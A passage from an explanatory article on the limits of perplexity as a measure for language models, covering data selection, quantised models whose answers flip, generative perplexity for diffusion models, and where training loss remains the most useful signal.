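Task scores are harder still to extrapolate. Lourie and colleagues cite their own earlier finding that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably.

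### No maximum score, and the same few test sets

Models can't reach a maximum score on perplexity as they can on some tests, so Kaplan and colleagues could use it to measure models with a thousand parameters and models with a billion. But if their scaling law held indefinitely, halving the loss by adding parameters alone would take about 9,000 times as many.

Shared test sets made perplexity scores comparable between papers. The main ones were the Penn Treebank, WikiText and the One Billion Word Benchmark, which Chelba and colleagues published in 2014 to measure progress in statistical language modeling. Researchers in the field understood what a record on one of these sets meant, which gave them a reason to keep reporting perplexity.

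Perplexity is now used partly out of habit. WikiText-2 is still a standard test of compressed models in 2026, even though its text may have leaked into training data. Scores on the same test set may also not be comparable. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (Sathyanarayanan and Xu, 2026) reports a perplexity of 7.90 for Qwen3-4B on the whole of WikiText-2 and 7.35 on 40 stretches of it. That 7% gap is as large as some of the compression damage the study was designed to measure.

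### Choosing training data

The same habit can mislead researchers who are deciding which texts to train on. In *Perplexed by Perplexity*, Ankner, Blakeney and colleagues (2024) used a model with 125 million parameters to compute the perplexity of each document in two training corpora, then trained larger models on half of the documents from each. For the Pile, a corpus from many curated sources, keeping the documents with the highest perplexity worked best. For Dolma, which consists mostly of web pages, it was best to keep the half in the middle of the perplexity range.

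These are the results for models with one billion parameters. The task score is an average over 33 question-answering tasks, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect:

| Training data | Test perplexity | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| The Pile, all documents | 7.83 | 13.73 |
| The Pile, highest-perplexity half | 8.51 | 15.62 |
| Dolma, all documents | 13.53 | 13.84 |
| Dolma, middle half | 14.33 | 15.35 |

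In both cases, the model with the worse perplexity did better on the tasks. The test text came from the original corpus, including the kinds of document that the selection had removed, so it favoured the model trained on everything. But models trained on the selected data did slightly worse at symbolic problem solving in all four comparisons, including two with three-billion-parameter models, so the overall result depends on which tasks are averaged.

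The choice of measure can also affect what researchers conclude about a method. In *When Less is More*, Marion and colleagues (2023) judged the trained models by perplexity. Selecting data with a 52-billion-parameter model gave a result 2.2% better than selecting it with a 124-million-parameter model, which suggested that a large scoring model was worth using. Ankner and colleagues measured performance on tasks instead and found that their small scoring model already brought a clear gain, though they didn't show that a larger one would add nothing.

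### Compressed models whose answers change

Developers often compress a model before releasing it, for example by quantisation, which stores its numbers with fewer bits. They want the compressed model to cost less to run but behave like the original. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) compared original and quantised models on seven tests. Up to 13.6% of the answers flipped from right to wrong or from wrong to right, but the two kinds of change nearly cancelled out, so accuracy changed by at most about 2%.

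Dutta and colleagues argue that perplexity can hide changes in the same way. If compression changes the probabilities of two tokens from 0.4 and 0.4 to 0.2 and 0.8, their product is still 0.16, so the perplexity is still 2.5. On WikiText-2, they found that the differences in log-probability between original and compressed models looked like symmetric noise, which would average out to zero.

The argument is slightly overstated, because noise does raise perplexity a little. Noise affects every token in the vocabulary, and rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1 raises the correct token's surprisal on average. If every token's log-probability gets independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 nats before rescaling, perplexity rises by less than 5%, although many close decisions between two answers could change.

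Sathyanarayanan and Xu rounded four models' intermediate values to four bits. With the best settings, perplexity rose by 6 to 16%, while accuracy on factual questions answered from memory fell by 10 to 23%. These percentages aren't on a common scale, so they don't by themselves prove that perplexity understates the damage. Which facts the models lost is better evidence. The rounding was six to eight times as likely to make a model lose a fact that none of the other models had as a fact that all of them had. Rare facts account for few of the tokens in ordinary text, so losing them barely affects the average.

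Perplexity was much better at ranking the settings. In 33 of 34 pairs of settings for the same model, the one with higher perplexity lost more factual accuracy. The ranking became less reliable when the settings produced different kinds of errors. On Llama-3.2-3B, replacing the rounding errors with random noise of the same size left perplexity unchanged but made the loss of accuracy on trivia questions 3.1 times as large.

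Relying on perplexity alone to evaluate compressed models is mostly a habit, since a better measure takes almost the same amount of computation. Dutta and colleagues recommend the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and the compressed model's. It needs no labels and only one extra run of the original model, and its rank correlation with the number of flipped answers was 0.98 on MMLU. Changes in opposite directions can't cancel out, because the divergence is never negative. Yet *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026) notes that researchers still usually judge methods that skip some of a model's layers by perplexity or by how often the tokens match the full model's.

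### Models without probabilities

Only a model that assigns probabilities has a perplexity, so a system that only ranks candidate words can't compete on this measure, however good its ranking is. Making perplexity the standard therefore limits which kinds of model researchers try to build. Probabilities are useful in practice, since a speech recogniser can combine them with evidence from the sound. But evaluators could test systems fairly without them by counting how many guesses a system needs to find each word, as Shannon did with people.

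The requirement also excludes models that produce probabilities evaluators can't access. The perplexity scorers in Inspect, UK AISI's testing software, need the probability of every token in the input, and only two of the services Inspect supports provide it.

*SOL* (2026) notes that likelihood bounds for diffusion models are hard to compare or missing, so researchers switched to generative perplexity for these models. It is even easier to adopt than held-out perplexity because the evaluator needs only samples and a public scorer, not access to the generator. Once the first papers published scores, later papers needed the same measure, and preferably the same scorer, for a comparison, which helps explain why GPT-2 Large is still used as a scorer.

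### Warnings beside the old number

Papers from late 2026 still report generative perplexity, but alongside other measures. Guo and colleagues also report unigram entropy and the share of repeated four-word sequences, and they write that readers must consider the three together. Doing so helped them interpret a variant of their method that lowered perplexity from 18.37 to 13.67 but raised repetition from 6.2% to 9.5%. Lower generative perplexity is still one of the two main results in their abstract.

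*Diffusion Language Models as Open Quantum Systems* reports the score with four other measures. It tests a method that lets a diffusion model mask and rewrite tokens in which it has little confidence. A language model compared each text with one written without rewriting, and a preference above 50% favours rewriting. These are the results for the medium-sized SEDD model, with 256 texts per row:

| When rewriting begins | Generative perplexity | Judge's preference | Change in repeated seven-token sequences (percentage points) |
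|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 33.12 | – | – |
| Near the end | 32.73 | 51.5% | −0.005 |
| Halfway | 27.52 | 62.0% | +0.025 |
| Near the start | 12.24 | 53.3% | +1.405 |

Starting to rewrite halfway is better than never rewriting, according to both perplexity and the judge. The earliest start has the best perplexity by a wide margin, but the judge rates it only slightly better than no rewriting. The other two models in the study showed the same pattern, so a researcher who looked only at perplexity would have chosen the wrong setting for all three.

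### Where perplexity is still the best choice

Perplexity is hard to replace for monitoring a training run because it is calculated from the loss, which is available at every step. Benchmarks give a slower and noisier signal of problems. In a preliminary run, Yandex saw a sudden jump in the loss and rapid growth in the outputs of some layers. Its engineers reproduced the fault in a smaller model and fixed it by penalising large outputs.

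Perplexity is also the best first test for comparing model designs and training settings on the same data. One run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 1,024 runs with 34 million, so small models allow a far wider search. Lourie and colleagues demonstrated this by testing whether the layers that keep a transformer's internal values in a stable range should come before or after its main operations. The field took nearly three years to settle on "before". Using models of up to 134 million parameters, they reached the same answer for the sizes they tested. For larger models, they forecast that "before" would stay ahead if both designs had the same E, but that "after" would eventually overtake it if E could differ.

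Lourie and colleagues go further and assume that models trained on the same data have equal abilities if their loss is equal. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* supports this over a wide range, since its models fell on a single curve of task performance against held-out loss. But the 26 long-context models in *Cracks in the Foundation* also shared their training data, and their loss predicted their scores poorly. Yandex's 42% agreement came from experiments to choose training settings, which probably also compared models of similar quality. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) found partial agreement between loss and accuracy. All seven models trained with its methods had higher average accuracy than the baseline, but their order by loss did not exactly match their order by accuracy.

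The loss is good for narrowing hundreds of options to a few, and task results are better for the final choice. Yandex used both when it adopted a new attention mechanism, which lowered the loss by only about 0.02 but raised mathematics scores by 2 to 6 percentage points. When the options differ in their training data, even the first selection needs task results, because a difference in loss may only reflect that one model's training data was closer to the test text.
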